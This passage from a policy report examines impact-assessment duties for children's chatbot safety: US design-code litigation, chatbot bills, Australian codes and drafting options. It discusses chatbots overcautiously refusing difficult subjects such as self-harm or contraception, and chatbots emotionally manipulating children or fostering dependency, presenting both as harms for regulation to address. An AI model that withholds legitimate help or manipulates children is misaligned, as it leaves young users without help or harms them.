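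The ruling still leaves room for a narrower duty. The court did not decide whether a state could require a DPIA limited to the collection of sensitive data and features that extend use. It also suggested that requiring companies to measure and report "certain types of risks" might be acceptable. As a contrast, it pointed to California privacy rules that make large companies report figures such as the number of deletion requests. That comparison gives drafters little help, because nearly any useful assessment involves judging risk, which counting deletion requests does not require.

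The court was mainly considering services that carry other people's speech, whereas a chatbot company generates the replies itself. A mother in Florida sued Character.AI over her son's suicide, and in May 2025 the federal judge in the case declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. If other courts agree, the censorship objection would be weaker for chatbots. The compelled speech objection would remain, because the company would still have to tell the state what it thinks is harmful to children.

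### Where the California case stands

The 2024 ruling sent most of the Act back to the trial court, which blocked the whole of it a second time. On 12 March 2026 the appeals court narrowed that order in the Ninth Circuit's *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026). The position since then is:

- **The DPIA duty** remains blocked. California did not challenge that in the second appeal.
- **The scope test and the age estimation duty** are no longer blocked. NetChoice had not shown that either was unconstitutional across the full range of businesses it covers.
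- **The limits on data use and the ban on "dark patterns"**, or manipulative design, remain blocked as too vague. Both use terms such as "materially detrimental" without making clear what they prohibit.

Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026) describes the provisions still blocked as among the Act's most consequential. The rulings so far are preliminary, based on what NetChoice is likely to prove, and the case has returned to the trial court. Holland & Knight (2026) point out that California agreed to pause enforcement the last time NetChoice renewed its challenge, so the Act may stay unenforced for some time.

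### How Maryland, Vermont and Nebraska drafted around the problem

Maryland's 2024 Kids Code kept the assessment but removed the references to harmful content. A company must consider whether its "data management or processing practices" could foreseeably lead to four kinds of harm to children: material physical or financial harm, extreme psychological or emotional harm, a highly offensive intrusion on privacy, or discrimination. The Code states that it does not require anyone to monitor or censor third-party content. That clause would not obviously exempt a chatbot's replies, since the company's own system writes them. But because the Code ties harm to data practices, it raises the same question that is disputed in the UK, whether a bad reply arises from data processing.

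Before the bill passed, Maryland's attorney general advised that it was "not clearly unconstitutional" but carried "some risk", according to The Daily Record's *Big Tech lawsuit over MD 'Kids Code' can move forward, judge rules* (2025). NetChoice sued in February 2025, and in November the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland refused to dismiss the case, *NetChoice v. Brown*. The judge called the DPIA duty "remarkably similar" to California's and held that NetChoice had plausibly claimed compelled speech. He had to accept NetChoice's factual claims as true at that stage, so the ruling did not establish that the duty is unlawful. MLex's *NetChoice can add commerce clause claim in Maryland Kids Code challenge* (2026) reports that in July 2026 he let NetChoice add a claim that the Code burdens trade between states, again without ruling on whether it is constitutional.

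The Kids Code remains in effect while the case continues, and the first assessments were due on 1 April 2026. Maryland's redraft has therefore lasted longer than California's original, but no court has approved it.

Vermont and Nebraska left out the assessment. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to an age-appropriate design code* (2025) instead creates a minimum duty of care, which applies from 1 January 2027. A company must ensure that its use of minors' data and the design of its service do not lead to reasonably foreseeable emotional distress, compulsive use or discrimination. The content a minor views cannot by itself establish distress or compulsive use. This limit protects the law against a free speech challenge, but it could exclude a single dangerous reply from a chatbot. Compulsive use of a companion character fits the duty much better. The governor had vetoed an earlier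 bill over First Amendment concerns, and nobody had challenged the new Act in court by mid-July 2026, according to Ungovr's *Vermont* (2026).

The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 504* (2025) requires specific tools and settings, including limits on time spent, and bans notifications to minors at night and during school hours. It originally covered only companies that earned at least half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data, which would have excluded most chatbot companies. Loeb & Loeb's *Children's Online Privacy in 2026* (2026) reports that an amendment removed that condition from 17 July 2026. Nebraska's general privacy law has a DPIA duty, but Legislative Bill 504 adds no assessment of harm to children. It also protects only registered users whom the company knows to be minors, so it does not cover a child who uses a chatbot without an account.

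NetChoice's 2026 lawsuit in Nebraska concerns a separate law on parental consent for social media, not the design code (U.S. District Court for the District of Nebraska, *Memorandum and Order*, 2026).

Dropping the assessment makes a law easier to defend in court, but companies then don't have to look for harms before launch. A careful company in Vermont would probably still write an assessment, because it needs to know which harms are foreseeable, but a careless one would not. The attorney general would then have no document to request from that company before a child was harmed.

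### Laws and bills written for chatbots

Most American chatbot proposals tell companies what their product must do. The main ones are:

| Law or proposal | Status | Assessment or audit | Main rules of conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | None, but yearly reports on crisis referrals from July 2027 | A protocol for suicidal users. For known minors, break reminders every three hours and limits on sexual content |
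| California AB 1064 | Vetoed in October 2025 | None in the final bill | No companion chatbots for children unless they are "not foreseeably capable" of listed harms |
| OpenAI and Common Sense Media's joint California proposal | Announced in January 2026 | Independent safety audits, with results going to the attorney general | Age assurance, parental controls and limits on emotional manipulation |
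| Federal GUARD Act | Introduced in October 2025 | None | A ban on AI companions for minors, with age verification |
| Federal CHATBOT Act | Introduced in April 2026 | Not among its main features | Parental control of time limits, privacy settings, rewards and notifications |

SB 243 covers "companion chatbots", a term it defines broadly enough to include some general-purpose ones. An earlier version of the bill required regular third-party audits, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed. The law still requires a yearly report, which is mostly a count of how often the company referred users to crisis services. This factual disclosure is closer to what the Ninth Circuit seemed willing to accept, but it is a poor measure of safety, because a rise in referrals could mean that more children are in distress or that the filter has improved.

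California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064 because he thought it could unintentionally ban children from using chatbots altogether. He had a point about the wording, because no number of successful tests can show that a chatbot is incapable of encouraging self-harm. A standard that companies can meet would have to set a maximum failure rate or require reasonable measures. The bill's first version included a standards board, risk levels and independent audits, but these were not in the version that reached the governor.

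OpenAI and Common Sense Media each proposed a California ballot measure, then agreed on a joint text. The joint text is the only American proposal in the table with an outside check on safety.

Loeb & Loeb note that Congress had not passed new children's privacy legislation by June 2026. A federal regulator can still collect some of the same evidence without a new law. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Snap and Character.AI, to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children.

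### Australia's two codes

Australia regulates harmful content and children's data separately, much as the UK does, but its content codes deal with chatbots more directly than the UK's Online Safety Act. According to *AI companions*, by Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, an existing standard requires high-risk generative AI services, including companion apps, to adopt safeguards against illegal and seriously harmful material. A second set of codes, covering material unsuitable for children, took effect for AI companions on 9 March 2026. Providers must assess the risk that their chatbot will produce sexual, violent or self-harm material for children, and adopt safeguards that match that risk, such as age checks. The maximum penalty is A$49.5 million.

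This assessment applies whether or not the chatbot uses personal data or searches the web, so it avoids the two main gaps in UK law. But it is organised around kinds of material, so it can miss dependency and withdrawal from other people, which the eSafety Commissioner also warns about. A chatbot can cause both without producing any restricted material.

Australia's Children's Online Privacy Code is closer to the UK Children's Code. In a 2024 Act, Parliament ordered the privacy regulator to write the code and set a deadline of 10 December 2026 for registering it. The code must explain how Australia's privacy principles apply to children, but the Act itself does not require it to include an impact assessment. Even a strict version would mainly protect children's data, so dangerous advice from chatbots would be left to the content codes.

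### Wider assessments proposed for AI

A child rights impact assessment covers a product's effects on all of a child's rights under the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, whether or not the product uses the child's data. UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, promotes these assessments and publishes guidance on AI and children, last revised in December 2025. In 2021 the UN committee that oversees the Convention said governments should require companies to carry out these assessments and publish them.

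For a chatbot, this approach adds three things to a DPIA. It covers harm to a girl who gets dangerous advice about cleaning products, even if nothing about her affected the reply. It counts benefits and excessive caution, so the assessment weighs a refusal to explain contraception as a harm. It also includes children who never use the chatbot, such as a pupil whose classmate uses it to write insults.

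The drawback is that rights often conflict, and the Convention doesn't rank them or provide a score. A company could write thoughtfully about privacy, play and freedom of expression without finding out how often its chatbot encourages a child to skip meals. In 2021, UNICEF tried out an earlier version of its AI guidance in eight case studies, including one of a mental health chatbot for teenagers at Helsinki University Hospital. These studies show that project teams could use the guidance, but UNICEF did not use them to measure whether it reduced harm.

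5Rights Foundation's Children & AI Design Code, published in 2025, sets out a procedure that covers an AI system from the first idea to its retirement. It applies to systems that affect children as well as those designed for them. Its main addition to a DPIA is continuous checking of the system itself, including its purpose, training, behaviour and the people responsible for it. A new model would therefore need a new check even if the company collected the same data. The code is voluntary. It gives people drafting an assessment good questions to answer, but nobody appears to have published a trial of it on a general-purpose chatbot, so the code is not yet proven to protect children.

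### The case against an assessment duty

NetChoice objects that the state is using privacy law to control speech. In a statement on its website about the 2024 ruling, it describes companies being forced to act as "roving censors", which would restrict lawful information for people of all ages. In Maryland, it argues that the DPIA makes websites "engage in self-criticism", according to Biometric Update's *Maryland age assurance lawsuit shows NetChoice digging in on First Amendment*. A commentary from AEI, a free-market think tank, also calls the reports unduly burdensome.

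*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) makes a more practical case against age checks for all users, content restrictions, time limits and bans for minors. Ambrose wrote it for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank whose funders include technology companies. She accepts that children's suicides and other recent events show "a clear need for effective chatbot regulations", but thinks legislators are reusing failed ideas from social media, including age verification, vague definitions of harm and claims about addiction. She expects the nearly 100 state bills on chatbots to create a patchwork of rules that is hard to follow and does little for children.

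Ambrose prefers parental controls, more research, industry standards and specific rules on conversations about suicide. She also proposes a "child flag", a setting that lets a parent mark a device as a child's so that apps can recognise it. The chatbot company would then not have to collect proof of age. But the flag is optional, so, like linked parental accounts, it would protect only children whose parents set it up.

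Some of this criticism is persuasive. A company that fears a penalty for harmful replies can reduce its risk by refusing to discuss difficult subjects. Arif and colleagues found this problem with self-harm. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) warned the Ninth Circuit that California's wording could apply to mental health resources and news about school shootings. California's eight questions didn't mention unhelpful refusals, but a drafter can address this criticism by making companies count them as failures.

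The parental controls and voluntary standards that the industry proposes instead may help, but neither requires a company to find out what its chatbot says to children before launching it. An impact assessment also looks like a modest burden for a large developer, which already tests its models and would mainly have to add scenarios involving children and write down the results. The burden would be much heavier for a small company.

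Supporters of design codes think the legal problem can be fixed. The privacy group EPIC argues in *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* that California could delete the vague terms and keep its limits on data use and manipulation. It adds that newer codes in Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina already avoid those terms. Johnson (2026), who advises Common Sense Media and filed a brief supporting California, also treats the March ruling as a guide to drafting in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*. The ACLU, which opposed the content provisions, welcomed the court's view that ordinary privacy rules are often constitutional (ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Cheers Ninth Circuit Decision to Block Content-Based Provisions*).

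These replies are a much stronger defence of the privacy rules than of the assessment. South Carolina's code doesn't require a DPIA either, according to Loeb & Loeb. Maryland's does, and it relies on the phrase "best interests of children". That was one of the terms that caused trouble in California, though Maryland's code defines it.

NetChoice has also begun to lose more often. In October 2026 it lost an appeal over Georgia's limits on social media for under-16s (Reason, *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law*, 2026). But that case was about access, so it doesn't show that a court would let a law compel companies to give opinions about harm.

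### Choices for someone drafting the duty

Evidence that children use a service should trigger the duty. The Ninth Circuit's 2026 ruling supports this, because the judges recognised that a test based on audience figures need not involve judging content. A percentage threshold alone could miss large services that many children use. A chatbot with 8 million users, 100,000 of them children, would fall below a 2% threshold like those in Vermont and Nebraska. The law could instead apply to services that exceed either a percentage or a fixed number of child users. It should also cover children without accounts, and apply even when the company processes no personal data, so that it includes chatbots that run entirely on a child's phone.

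The **list of harms** depends on the country. Outside the United States, a drafter can name the conversational harms: dangerous advice, encouragement of self-harm, sexual role-play, emotional dependence and refusals that leave a child without help. The duty should cover harm from "the service's design, outputs or use of data", which would settle the UK argument about whether it applies to a chatbot's replies. In the United States, the safer list is limited to data practices and features that prolong use. That list would cover a chatbot that begs a child to stay, but probably not one that recommends a starvation diet.

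**Required tests** would provide evidence for the likelihood scores, which would otherwise be guesses. The law could require multi-turn tests for each age group on the version that children will use, and make the company report the number of tests and every failure. A regulator or standards body should set the details, because a test written into a statute would soon be out of date. Drafting such a requirement is harder in the United States, because someone has to decide which replies count as failures. The state may be compelling the company's opinion if it leaves that decision to the company, or regulating speech by content if it makes the decision itself. Measurements such as session length, late-night use and age prediction errors avoid most of this difficulty.

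**Outside review** is the part of the UK's approach least worth copying, because a company has to consult the regulator only if it rates its own remaining risk as high. A better law would require every large provider to file its assessment with the regulator, which could choose some for a full audit. The auditor should be able to run new tests on the live product, and the company should not be able to replace an auditor whose results it dislikes.

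Keeping reports confidential reduces the burden on companies, but the public then learns nothing from them, a trade-off the Ninth Circuit noticed in 2024. A reasonable compromise is to publish a redacted summary like the ICO's account of Snap's DPIA, with test results added. In the United States, publishing opinions about harm would probably make the constitutional problem worse, so drafters there should limit publication to measurements.

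Rules on **updates** should apply before a change reaches children. Maryland gives companies 90 days after a material change to their processing to review the assessment. If the company behind the imaginary chatbot changed its model and the rate stayed at 200 unsafe replies a week, the chatbot could give about 2,600 more before the review was due. The law should name changes to the model, standing instructions, memory and age settings as triggers for a review, to avoid arguments over whether a new model changes the processing. It should also require the company to repeat its tests before releasing any of these changes to children.
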